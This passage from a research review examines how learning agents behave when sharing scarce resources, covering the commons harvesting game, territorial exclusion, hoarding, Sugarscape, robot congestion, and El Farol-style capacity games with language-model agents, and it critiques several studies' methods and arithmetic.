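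The recovery through conflict also depends on the learning algorithm. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reproduced both the collapse and the later change in behavior with deep Q-networks, the kind of learner that Perolat and colleagues used. But agents trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly from fresh experience, kept overharvesting even with longer training and different settings.

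### How many harvesters are too many

In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) varied the number of agents directly, starting training with one and adding others until there were seven. In their version of the game, PPO agents harvest six patches, and regrowth in each patch is proportional to the number of apples left there.

A lone agent collected more apples than any larger group did in total. Groups of two to four still did well in all five training runs, but with five to seven agents the harvest collapsed. Because the map stayed the same as agents were added, the experiment can't separate the effect of density from the effect of having fewer apples per agent.

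The researchers then changed the incentives while keeping all seven agents. Each agent kept a fraction s of its own reward and split the rest equally among the other six. The harvest recovered fully once s fell to 0.29, where each agent gave about 12% of its reward to each of the others. The group collected an average of 540 apples per episode at s = 0.29, compared with 295 at s = 0.33.

Sharing rewards gave each of the seven agents a larger stake in regrowth, and they could then sustain the apples without any agents being removed. Coordination remained a problem, however, even when the agents effectively had a team reward. Willis and colleagues point out that the group would have collected more if one agent had used the policy learned by an agent trained alone and the other six had stood idle in an empty corner.

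Adding agents to a shared world isn't always harmful. In another game in the same study, eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, and the total reward rose as the researchers added agents. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which the resource declines as the number of competing populations grows, but under some conditions never runs out.

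Language models can fail in the same way when a fixed pool must supply more agents. *Theory of Scene* (2026) used GovSim, a simulation in which models decide how much to take from a shared resource such as a fishery. The pool held 100 units however many agents used it. With 100 agents, the sustainable share was half a unit each, but agents could take only whole units, so half had to take nothing for the harvest to be sustainable. All the standard methods nearly collapsed with 50 agents. A method that divided the sustainable harvest by the number of agents kept its results steady up to 20 agents in two of the scenarios, and with 50 agents it preserved the resource for more than half of the simulation.

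### Conflict and reward as measures of success

A designer who judged training in the commons game by peace alone would rate the version without a weapon best, even though its agents often left the orchard bare by the end of the episode. Fighting helped the orchard recover by keeping agents from harvesting, but they could have achieved the same thing by taking turns, so the recovery doesn't show that fighting was a good solution.

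Perolat and colleagues also combined policies that used the beam with policies that didn't, and measured the return of each. After 500 episodes of training, replacing a shooter with a peaceful agent lowered the returns of all the others because it added another harvester. After 3,000 episodes, an agent got a higher return by using the beam whatever the others did, so the stable outcome was for everyone to shoot. But the group's average return was highest when seven agents didn't use the beam and the rest did, so the group benefited from some fighting, but less than individual incentives produced.

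An agent that uses the beam to drive others out of a territory can then harvest it sustainably. Walls that make this easier also increase inequality.

Reward alone would have been just as misleading. During the tragedy phase, agents became better at finding and picking apples while their rewards fell by more than half. By the maturity phase, the clumsy, peaceful agents had become skilled and fought each other, but their average reward was back near its starting level. Someone who compared only the starting and final rewards might conclude that training had changed very little.

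Since then, researchers have found the same problem in worlds where the food supply can't collapse. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) compared two hand-written programs in a survival game. Both gathered food with the same logic, but one could also fight. Among copies of themselves, the foragers lived for an average of 252 time steps, while the fighters, whose neighbors could attack them, lived for 77.

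### Spreading out in Neural MMO

Agents in a crowd can also avoid one another. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) studied this in an earlier version of the same survival game, which is modeled on online games with many players. Each agent starts at a random point along the edge of the map, carrying 32 units of food and 32 of water, and uses one unit of each per time step. It earns 1 point for every step it stays alive.

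Water never runs out, but food can. Stepping on a forest tile gives an agent 5 units of food and empties the tile, which then has a 2.5% chance of regrowing on each step. A tile therefore takes 40 steps to regrow on average. An agent uses 40 units of food in that time, so it needs at least eight forest tiles. Sixteen agents need at least 128 tiles, and 128 agents need more than 1,000. Unlike apples in the commons game, forest tiles regrow regardless of the state of their neighbors, so a crowd can't permanently destroy the food supply, even if some agents starve.

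On a fixed map, agents that trained in larger populations explored more of the territory. A single agent can survive near the edge, but in a crowd the nearby tiles are often depleted, so agents do better by moving inland. Agents trained in larger populations also learned early in training to predict a shorter life when another agent was close.

The researchers separately varied the number of populations, each with its own neural network. With one population, agents tended to follow a single path deep into the map. With eight, they took many shorter paths, and the populations settled in different regions. Suarez and colleagues explain that agents sharing a network can't outcompete one another, so they look for an area large enough to feed them all. The maps show that populations specialized by place, but not that they mastered different skills.

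The researchers compared the agents' abilities by training groups with maximum sizes of 16, 32, 64 and 128, then placing pairs of groups in the same world. Agents from the larger groups always survived longer. But the larger groups also contained more separate networks, from one in the smallest to eight in the largest, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of crowding. Agents from populations of every size explored well when they were trained on many random maps instead of one.

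The 2021 study included a simpler test, with maximum populations of 4, 32 and 256 and no combat. Agents from the smallest population foraged only near their starting points, while those from larger populations learned to cover the whole map. When the researchers moved agents trained in small populations into more crowded worlds, the agents starved because they stayed near their starting points even when crowded.

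These results don't show that crowding makes agents peaceful, because the 2021 test gave them no way to fight, and in the 2019 study the regional pattern became less clear when agents had some incentive to attack. Moving away is most attractive when there is food elsewhere and fighting is impossible or risky. In the commons game, twelve skilled agents could strip the entire map, which left few better places to go.

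A population can grow without becoming more crowded if its map grows too. Bejjani and colleagues started every world with one agent per 32 squares, from 128 agents on the smallest map to 32,768 on the largest. On the larger maps, agents with a built-in compass more reliably evolved long trips inland to gather resources, and their populations died out less often. Since the initial density was the same, at least part of the benefit of large numbers can come from scale alone.

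Ecologists' standard prediction, called the ideal free distribution, is that foragers should divide among patches in proportion to the food in each, so that none would gain by moving. If one patch supplies 500 units of food and another 1,000, thirty foragers should split into 10 and 20, which gives each forager 50 units. In *Evolutionary Dispersal of Ecological Species via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning agents with two patches of these sizes split in roughly the predicted proportion.

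Foragers don't always distribute themselves so closely in proportion to the food. Wilkerson (2026), in *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation*, measured how strongly the number of foragers rose with the richness of a patch. A slope of 1 means perfect proportion. Four kinds of PPO learner had slopes between 0.69 and 0.97, which means too few of them went to the rich patches. A swarm that followed fixed rules without learning had a slope of about 1, though the best learners collected more than the swarm where food was scarce.

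### When population size follows returns

In Neural MMO, the researchers chose the maximum population. Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, made crowding a consequence of success. They divided 960 individuals among separate copies of a game, called islands. Individuals of the same species share a neural network, and each species has a weight wᵢ for every island i. The chance that one of its members plays the next episode on that island is

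μ(i) = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

When members of a species earn more on an island, the species' weight there rises and more of them arrive in later episodes. An extra term in the update keeps a few individuals on the poorer islands. The total population never changes, so when one island gains individuals, others lose them. A policy that works well at low density brings in more individuals, and the crowding may make it stop working.

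The researchers tested this in Clamity, a game in which young clams swim around and then settle permanently. A settled clam grows a shell and earns reward by filtering food, but shells that touch earn nothing. The richest spots are more than 10 steps from the start. A lone agent does better the sooner it settles, so it learns to settle at once and never finds the richest spots. In a crowd, settling at once means touching other shells, so agents swim farther out and eventually reach them.

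Agents that trained mostly in crowds still swam to the rich spots when tested alone. Agents that trained alone never learned to, and adding a reward for curiosity led them to discover the spots only occasionally.

The most successful islands usually ended up with about 32 individuals. Training with a fixed population of 32 also led agents to the rich spots, but less consistently, and they later went back to settling immediately. A large enough crowd was therefore sufficient for agents to find the rich spots, but letting the population size change seemed to make this more reliable. Clamity has no attack action, so the experiment can't show whether agents would have fought for space instead.

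Another game, Allelopathy, rewards specialization. Two types of shrub suppress each other's growth, and an agent earns more by eating the same type repeatedly. An agent that eats only one type also benefits from neighbors that eat the other, because they clear away the competing shrubs. Four species earned more than one, both per individual and in total, even though the islands reached the same population size. Each of the four species had its own network and could learn one role, while a single network had to learn both roles and when to use each. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) also reports that competition made learners specialize, even without a bonus for doing so.

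In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let the total population change too. They adapted the commons game to hold thousands of evolving agents, which reproduce if they keep their energy high enough and die if it falls too low. The world never resets, so each generation inherits the resources the previous one left. In the run they analyzed in detail, the population grew until it had nearly wiped out the resources. Some agents then evolved to stay beside a patch and eat from it only occasionally, while others traveled long distances and ate what they found.

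The researchers tested 50 evolved agents, each on its own. Nine of them ate less readily when resources were abundant than when they were scarce. In a further test, the agents could reproduce, and consumption rose as newcomers appeared. The group then slowed down again, spread out and stayed near resources without eating them. In three of the five runs, such restraint did not evolve in time, and the system collapsed after several generations.

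## Exclusion, territory and hoarding

An agent that leaves apples to regrow gains nothing if a neighbor picks them first. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of more than 50 multi-agent worlds, explains the problem using the last apple in a patch of the commons game. Picking that apple ends all growth in the patch, so an agent on its own has no reason to pick it until the episode is nearly over. If other agents are around, it does better to take the apple than to risk losing it to one of them. An agent that can keep all the others away can wait, just as it would if it were alone.

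### What each behavior needs from the environment

An agent holds territory when it keeps others out of a particular place. An agent in Gathering that shoots any rival it sees keeps that rival from the apples, but it holds no territory. Hoarding means holding more than one can use. An agent can hoard without excluding anyone, and it can defend a territory while taking only what it needs.

To exclude a rival, an agent needs a means of blocking it, such as a beam, a wall, its own body or money. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which three profit-seeking agents need the same computer processor and can pay for guaranteed priority. An agent that could always afford the fee could shut out the others without force.

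A territory also needs a boundary that the agent can defend without spending all its time on patrol. Agents can sometimes build one, as in *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023), where agents in a strategy game learned to place city tiles in a long row as a defense against enemies. The game's rules made the two sides enemies from the start, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of shortage. Territorial behavior may not need a shortage of food, since the language-model agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) showed more of it when food was abundant than in other conditions.

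Hoarding requires storage and a limit on how much an agent can use at once. The Gathering game and the commons game have neither. An apple becomes a point as soon as an agent picks it, and the agent always benefits from another point.

Stored food can also be stolen. *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers* describes two strategies among rodents. Larder-hoarders keep their food in one place and guard it fiercely, while scatter-hoarders spread small unguarded caches over their home range and lose more to thieves. *A Game of Hide and Seek* notes that scatter-hoarders also have more hiding places to remember. A simulated agent would likewise have to choose between spending time guarding its store and using memory to keep track of where it hid it.

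### One agent with a beam

In the main version of the commons game, all twelve agents could fire the beam. Perolat and colleagues also ran a version in which only one could, to see whether an agent would learn to hold part of the map. They reasoned that it would need some advantage over the others to do so.

Over repeated training runs, the agent with the beam learned to drive the others out of one area and stay there. The researchers measured each agent's range by how much its position varied during an episode. The armed agent covered less ground than the other eleven and collected more apples. It generally kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory, while the unarmed agents stripped the rest of the map.

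Every agent was learning to increase its own reward, and the armed one had no more concern for the future than the others, but only it could reliably collect what it left to grow. Perolat and colleagues note that people have made similar arrangements in lobster fisheries, and that players in laboratory versions of the game have divided the resource into territories.

The armed agent did well compared with neighbors who had run out of apples, but the experiment doesn't show that the group gained from the territory. The territory also didn't necessarily cause the neighbors' shortage. If it covered a tenth of the map, the other eleven agents would share the remaining nine-tenths, which is only about 2% more crowded than twelve agents sharing the whole map. Agents often exhausted the apples even when none of them had a beam.

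One small territory therefore takes little from everyone else. The effect is larger when agents can claim all the good places.

### Rooms with one entrance

Perolat and colleagues tested this by giving all twelve agents the beam and changing the walls. One map had four regions, each with a single entrance. A second map gave each region two more entrances, and a third had no interior walls. The apples were in the same positions on all three, so the maps differed only in how easily an agent could keep others out.

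Rewards were more unequal on the map where each walled area had a single entrance. An agent that learned early to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. Learning early gave no such advantage when there were several entrances or no walls. Because the researchers kept the supply of apples and the number of agents the same, this is strong evidence that the inequality came from agents' ability to exclude others.

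Twelve agents cannot each own a region when there are only four. If four agents each collected a quarter of the apples and the other eight got none, the equality measure would be 1/3, compared with 1 for an even split. The actual results may have been less extreme, but the example shows how a map can limit the number of agents that benefit from exclusion.

The researchers then checked whether the same agent stayed ahead. For each map, they picked the agent that had done best over the first 1,000 episodes and followed its rewards through the rest of training. On the map with four equal rooms, its lead eventually disappeared. On another map, they placed the apples in one room closer together, which made them regrow faster, and the early leader kept its advantage for the rest of training.

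A likely explanation is that agents that learn late can still find an equally good room when all four are alike, but learning the same skill doesn't help them much when one room is richer and another agent already holds it.

In Territory, a game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, agents earn reward from walls they have painted in their own color. After the paint has dried for 25 steps, each wall has a 1% chance per step of producing a reward, so an agent with 20 walls averages one reward every five steps. Two hits with a beam remove an agent for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed.

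In one version, the agents start in separate rooms and could each stay in their own. This peaceful division lasts only if no agent finds it worthwhile to invade first, because an agent that breaks into a neighbor's room leaves its own undefended, which gives others a reason to invade. Agapiou and colleagues warn that a single greedy agent can set off a wider conflict and that destroyed walls never come back.

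### Reading the Schelling diagram

The conflict between what helps one agent and what helps the group is easiest to see in a Schelling diagram. Perolat and colleagues drew one for the open map. It plots average returns against the number of peaceful agents, with separate curves for armed agents, peaceful agents and all agents together.

Late in training, agents did better armed than peaceful, however many of the others were peaceful. The stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, was therefore for no agent to be peaceful, although the group as a whole did best with seven peaceful agents.

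The following numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that the researchers found:

| | 7 peaceful, 5 armed | 6 peaceful, 6 armed | All 12 armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Return per peaceful agent** | 60 | 62 | – |
| **Return per armed agent** | 90 | 82 | 65 |
| **Average over all agents** | 72.5 | 72 | 65 |

If one of the seven peaceful agents takes up the beam, its return rises from 60 to 82. The six that remain peaceful gain 2 each, since the newly armed agent spends less time harvesting and removes some of their rivals. But the five already armed agents lose 8 each, because they now face another agent that can shoot back. The twelve agents together lose 6. Each further switch also benefits the agent that makes it, and the group ends up at 65.

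Once more than five agents in the experiment were peaceful, an extra peaceful agent raised the returns of the armed agents and lowered those of the other peaceful ones. The best mix for the group therefore benefited its members very unequally, with the five armed agents doing well partly because the seven peaceful ones couldn't defend themselves.

### Robots that never left the charger

Selfish rewards are enough to explain exclusion in the commons game, but exclusion can also appear when agents have nothing to gain from it individually. In *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, Gomes and Christensen (2013) found this with three simulated robots and one charging station.

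Each robot started with 1,000 units of energy and used between 5 and 10 units per second, depending on how hard its motors worked. A trial lasted 250 seconds. The station supplied 100 units per second, but it held only one robot at a time, and the robot had to stop completely to charge.

All three robots had plenty of time to charge. A robot driving at full speed throughout would need 2,500 units, 1,500 more than it started with, and could get the extra units in 15 seconds at the station. Three such robots would need the station for about 45 of the 250 seconds.

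Evolution often failed to find this solution. In some runs, the robots saved energy by never moving, and all of them ran out of power before the end. In others, one robot found the station and never left it, so the other two ran out of power.

The scoring rules out the obvious explanation. All three robots ran copies of the same controller, and they received one score as a group:

0.9 × (share of robots alive at the end) + 0.1 × (average energy, as a share of the maximum)

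The robot on the charger gained nothing, and it had no genetic rival in the arena. Under this formula, a group with three survivors would score at least 0.9. Groups in which one robot blocked the station scored only about 0.38, mostly from the single survivor. Groups that never moved scored about 0.04.

Blocking was therefore a bad solution, but much better than the one before it. To improve on it, a controller has to leave the station once it is charged, let the others in and find its way back. A mutant that learns only to leave will probably lose the one survivor and score worse than its parent. Selection can therefore keep discarding the intermediate steps toward sharing, even though sharing would help every copy of the controller.

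Gomes and Christensen escaped the trap by using novelty search, which rewards controllers for behaving differently from earlier ones. They based 70% of each controller's selection score on novelty and 30% on fitness. After 250 generations, every version of this method had produced better controllers than selection on fitness alone, with the same robots, station and fitness formula.

Sharing rewards was enough to restore the harvest in the commons experiment by Willis and colleagues, but blocking still emerged in the charging task, where the score was already fully shared. A designer who sees one robot occupying a resource should therefore check both who receives the reward and whether the training method could have found a better solution.

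### Wealth in Sugarscape

Sugarscape is the best-known simulation in which agents accumulate more than they need. Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented it in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. In JuliaDynamics' later implementation, *Sugarscape*, 250 agents live on a 50-by-50 grid with two sugar-rich peaks and a desert. Each square's sugar grows back by one unit per step, up to four units on the richest squares.

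The agents differ in how far they can see, how much sugar they burn per step and how long they can live. At every step, an agent moves to the unoccupied square with the most sugar within view and collects all of it. It adds the sugar to its store and subtracts what it burned. If nothing is left, it dies, and a new agent with random traits takes its place.

The agents start with between 5 and 25 units of sugar each, spread evenly over that range. Over time, a few become much richer than the rest. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Societies* (1997) reports Epstein as saying that this skewed distribution appeared in run after run, under many variations of the rules.

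The simulation shows how inequality can arise from simple rules, but it doesn't show agents learning to hoard, because the rules make them collect all the sugar they find. Agents can store unlimited sugar, and in the basic model they can't steal it from each other. Suppose two agents each collect 4 units per step. If one burns 1 unit per step and the other burns 4, the first will have accumulated 180 units after 60 steps and the second will have accumulated none.

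The model does show that a large store of sugar can change later competition. When Epstein and Axtell let agents pass their sugar to their offspring, average eyesight got worse over the generations. Epstein explained that inherited wealth protected agents with poor vision from natural selection. Later work with language models, such as *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), replaces the fixed movement rule with the language models' choices.

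### Evidence that agents learn to hoard

There is little evidence that agents learn to hoard because supplies are short. The most direct result comes from *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment* (Nguyen, 2025), in which four agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO could carry berries and leave them for one another at a central spot. Over about 3,000 episodes, the agents came to hold berries for longer and almost stopped dropping them. The pattern appeared across ten training runs with different random seeds.

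Nguyen calls this hoarding and describes it as suboptimal, since the agents missed the benefits of giving. But holding berries for a long time doesn't show that the agents were keeping a reserve. Early in training, agents drop things partly because they act at random. They may have stopped because dropping a berry brought a reward only if another agent later returned the favor, which is hard to learn. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could make future supplies less reliable and see whether the agents held more.

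Agents that can store resources don't always hoard them. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents that could pick up and drop resources learned to exchange them and to tolerate some theft. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022), agents grew, traded and ate fruit. They carried a surplus of the fruit they were good at producing so that they could trade it, and some became merchants who bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive.

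The clearest recent case of an agent learning to accumulate resources involves no competitors. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) trained an agent to maximize empowerment, which is roughly how much control it has over its future. In Crafter, a survival game with mining and toolmaking, the agent quickly gathered many resources and used them to make tools, because resources kept more options open. An agent with that goal might also have a reason to keep resources from others, but an experiment with only one agent can't test this.

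An agent whose reserves are capped may learn to wait instead. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), foragers wasted any food that took them above 100 units of satiety. Those that could sense their own satiety learned to pause in front of food when nearly full and eat it later. They spent more than twice as much time standing still as foragers without that sense. Storing food this way only works if no other agent takes it. The restrained foragers of Hamon and colleagues also risked losing food to others when they left it to spread.

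Saving also requires an agent to give enough weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, food eaten 50 steps from now is worth only about 0.5% as much as food eaten now. *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (2026) found that agents with low discount factors couldn't learn to cultivate plants, because the harvest came long after the work. Agents also rarely discovered farming where wild food was abundant, even though they could have gained more by farming. This suggests that some scarcity helps agents learn to provide for the future, though these agents did so by growing more food rather than by keeping it from others.

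### Sustainability and inequality

An agent that holds a territory can preserve its apples without trusting another agent or understanding why the stock is shrinking elsewhere. Agapiou and colleagues add that agents learn sustainable harvesting more easily after they have learned to keep others out. This is an advantage for independent learners that can't negotiate.

Exclusion isn't necessarily good for the group. If four agents collect 30 apples each and eight collect none, the average is 10, the same as if all twelve had collected 10. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that their main score, the average return of the agents under test, is the same for both outcomes. They treat exclusion as the best solution on their walled maps but say that taking turns could produce an equally large harvest with less inequality. They have never seen agents learn to take turns on their own, and taking turns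 would require a lot of trust.

The importance of the inequality also depends on how long it lasts. The case for exclusion is weakest on the map with one rich room, where the benefits depend on arrival order and the other agents couldn't have made up the difference by becoming more skilled.

Other arrangements can protect a resource without private territories. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), an AI system decided how to divide a common pool among four human players. It produced about 150% more surplus than a proportional rule, the best of the simpler methods, and distributed it more equally. The pool lasted to the end in 65% of the games. All four players were still receiving a share in about 36% of games, while in the other 29% where the pool lasted, at least one player was left out.

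## Congestion when demand exceeds capacity

In the charging task, one robot kept the others from the station by never leaving it. Agents can also lose the use of a resource when too many try to use it at once, even if nobody blocks it, fights over it or uses it up. Suppose nine programs each have one job to run and can choose between a server with room for six jobs and one with room for two. If all nine choose the larger server, three jobs can't run there, while the smaller server stands idle. Both servers have the same room in the next round.

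The programs choose servers at the same time, and their combined choices determine which server is crowded, so they can't simply avoid it.

### Robots in one another's way

The simplest kind of congestion is physical. In *Mathematical Model of Foraging in a Group of Robots*, Lerman and Galstyan (2002) modeled robots that gather scattered objects and have to steer around one another. When the robots only picked objects up, larger groups collected more in total but less per robot. When they also had to carry the objects to a home area, the total rose with group size up to a point and then fell.

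As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose a lone robot delivers 1 object per minute, and each additional robot lowers every robot's rate by 0.05 objects per minute.

| Robots | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objects per robot per minute** | 1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| **Objects per minute in total** | 1 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 |

Each robot added after the first lowers the output per robot. The eleventh delivers 0.5 objects per minute but reduces the output of each of the other ten by 0.05, so the total doesn't change. Every robot after that lowers the total, and twenty robots deliver no more than one would. This happens even though the robots all work on the same task and the objects haven't run out.

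### The El Farol bar problem and the minority game

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a similar problem in which agents must guess what the others will do. A bar in Santa Fe, the El Farol, is enjoyable if no more than 60 of 100 regulars turn up, and unpleasant otherwise. Each regular decides independently whether to go, knowing only the attendance in past weeks.

No forecast that everyone shares can be right. If all 100 agents expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed, while if they all expect a crowd, they stay home and it is empty. Arthur therefore gave each agent its own set of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", and had it act on whichever had worked best recently. As *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains, average attendance then stays near the threshold but fluctuates a lot.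 When attendance is low, more of the rules predict room at the bar, which brings people back.

If agents ignore the past and go with probability 0.6, attendance also averages 60, but it would exceed 60 by chance on slightly less than half of nights. The bar would never be overcrowded if the same 60 people always went and the other 40 never did. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) cites Whitehead (2008), in which reinforcement learning leads a population to sort itself this way. The outcome is as unequal as the exclusion in the walled orchard, though nobody keeps the 40 out by force.

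Challet and Zhang (1997) reduced the problem to the minority game, in which an odd number of agents each choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. With seven agents, at most three can win a round. Agents whose strategies differ can keep the split close to even, while agents with similar strategies tend to crowd onto the same side.

### Seven small language models

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) uses a game of this kind to test whether more sophisticated agents share a resource better. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request one unit of a resource that can serve C of them, with C between 1 and 6. If more than C agents request one, the system overloads. An agent scores a point for requesting when there is no overload or for holding back when there is, and loses a point otherwise.

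Each agent uses a language model from the GPT-2, OPT or Pythia family, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Johnson chose these models, which are tiny by current standards, to represent software that runs on a device without an internet connection. The model receives a string of digits giving the number of requests in recent rounds and predicts the next digit. Outside code adds the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C, the capacity. The sum, L, is the model's estimate of the chance that the next round's demand will fit within capacity.

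The agent then requests with probability

d L + (1 − d)(1 − L)

where d is a number between 0 and 1 that Johnson calls the agent's disposition. If L is 0.3, an agent with d = 1 follows the forecast and requests 30% of the time, while an agent with d = 0 does the opposite and requests 70% of the time. An agent with d = 0.5 requests half the time whatever the forecast.

Johnson compared five populations:

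| Level | Population |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identical agents that each request with probability C/7 |
| 2 | Identical language models, with dispositions that adapt to the score |
| 3 | Different language models, with every disposition fixed at 1 |
| 4 | Different language models, with dispositions that adapt |
| 5 | The same as level 4, with agents also sorted into groups |

He calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the other three, with 20 random seeds of 500 rounds at each capacity.

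When capacity was less than about half the number of agents, the level 1 population overloaded least often and the level 2 population most often. Levels 4 and 5 almost never overloaded once capacity was above about 60% of the number of agents. The curves for all five levels crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents, and Johnson found a crossover at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents. At capacity 1, the level 5 population overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet its most successful agents, those with high dispositions, won 84% of the time.

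Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents determines whether more sophisticated agents help. He recommends identical cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations, but a mix of models that learn if the cars share five.

### How often coin flips would overload

Johnson built the level 1 agents to request with probability C/7, so their average demand equals capacity. This gives them an advantage unrelated to their simplicity, because the other agents never receive the capacity or the number of agents.

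Their average demand probably starts near half the population instead. In the main experiments, the seven dispositions start evenly spread from 0 to 1. If the models all make the same forecast, the request formula averages exactly 1/2 across the seven agents for any value of L, because a change in the forecast that lowers some agents' requests raises others' by the same amount. Average demand is then 3.5, whether capacity is 1 or 6. Dispositions change as the agents adapt, but Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 stayed around 3 to 4 even when capacity was higher.

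Johnson's paper doesn't compare the populations with agents that flip a fair coin, but the comparison is easy to make. If seven agents each request independently with probability p, the chance that exactly k of them request is

[7! / (k! (7 − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)⁷⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for every k above C gives the overload rate:

| Capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each agent requests half the time** | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% | 1% |
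| **Each agent requests with probability C/7** | 26% | 32% | 35% | 36% | 36% | 34% |

The two rows cross between capacities 3 and 4, as they do in Johnson's results. At capacity 1, agents that choose by coin flip overload the resource in 94% of rounds, close to the 91.5% he reports for level 5. Much of the crossover may therefore come from average demand staying near half the population rather than from the agents' intelligence.

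Coin flips can't explain all the results. At level 3 every disposition is 1, so average demand follows the models' forecasts and needn't be near half. The differences between levels 2, 4 and 5 must also come from something else, such as how often the agents make the same choice at the same time. To separate the effect of sophistication from the effect of knowing the ratio, an experimenter could tell all five populations the ratio, or run a version of level 1 in which agents request half the time.

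A low overload rate isn't always a good result, since agents that never requested anything would never overload the system. At capacity 5, agents that flip coins overload the system less than agents that request with probability 5/7, mainly because they request less. They also leave more capacity unused, an average of 1.6 units per round compared with about 0.5.

Moving up the five levels adds variety among the models, an adjustable number and some outside code, but it doesn't make any individual model more capable. The experiment is therefore about the design of a population, and its title claims more than the experiment tested.

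### Grouping and winning

At level 5, code outside the language models sorts the agents into groups. An agent grows more loyal to its group when they do well, and when its loyalty falls below a threshold, the code moves it to the group whose disposition best matches its own. In a typical run, the agents settled within about 50 rounds into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Johnson calls the groups tribes and compares them to the boys in *Lord of the Flies*, but he says it is an open question whether such agents would form groups without the added code.

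Grouping reduced overload when capacity was low and increased it when capacity was high. A small change to the coin-flip example gives the same pattern. Suppose each group of three acts as a block, and each block and the remaining agent independently request half the time. At capacity 2, the system overloads whenever at least one block requests, which happens in 75% of rounds, compared with 77% in the original example. At capacity 5, it overloads whenever both blocks request, which happens in 25% of rounds, compared with 6% in the original. Johnson reports a larger reduction at capacity 2, of 11.9 percentage points.

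Johnson attributes this reduction to small groups limiting how far demand can swing, compared with a herd of seven. But when average demand exceeds capacity, larger swings can make overloads rarer, because they create more rounds in which almost everyone holds back. Seven agents that always moved together and requested half the time would overload a capacity of 2 in only 50% of rounds, but those overloads would be more severe, which a count of overloads doesn't show.

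At capacity 1, the agents that scored well did so mostly by holding back while others overloaded the system, so they rarely got to use the resource. The system avoided overload in only 8.5% of rounds, so no agent can have won more than 8.5% of rounds by requesting. At least 76 of the 84 percentage points must therefore come from rounds in which the winning agents held back.

### Larger commercial models

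Mori and Johnson used much more capable models in a similar game, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. This time each agent knew the number of players and the capacity, and saw attendance for the last five to ten rounds. Many also had a short personality description, such as cautious or optimistic. The researchers ran 43 games of 30 to 100 rounds each.

With four agents and a capacity of 2, a group of larger models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. A group of smaller models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Agents that chose by coin flip would overload it in 31.25%.

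Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in their personality descriptions and in how the researchers added randomness, so model size may not have caused the difference. The descriptions can matter a lot. In runs with three large models and a capacity of 1, overload ranged from 25% when all three agents were described as cautious to 89% when all three were described as optimistic.

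The coin-flip comparison also measures the models against behavior that the scoring doesn't reward. Each agent was prompted to maximize its own payoff under the same scoring rule as in Johnson's game. With four agents and a capacity of 2, suppose the other three flip coins. An agent that requests wins if at most one of the others does, which happens half the time. An agent that holds back wins only if all three of the others request, which happens one time in eight. Requesting is the better choice, so an agent that follows its instructions will request more than half the time.

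If all four agents reason this way, the advantage of requesting disappears once each requests about 65% of the time. They then overload the system in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate of 53.8% is therefore close to what the incentives would produce, and only the larger models did noticeably worse. For three agents and a capacity of 1, Mori and Johnson similarly calculate that the number of winners is highest when each agent requests half the time, though this overloads the system in half of all rounds.

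Their main explanation for the overloads is that models which reason alike make the same choices at the same time. In theory this matters a lot. If N agents each request with probability p and every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of demand is

N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For four agents that each request half the time, a correlation of 0.5 between their choices raises the variance of the total number of requests per round from 1 to 2.5. But in the runs where all three agents had the same personality, their choices from round to round were almost uncorrelated. The optimists overloaded the system because each requested so often. Three independent agents that each request 80% of the time would overload a capacity of 1 in about 90% of rounds.

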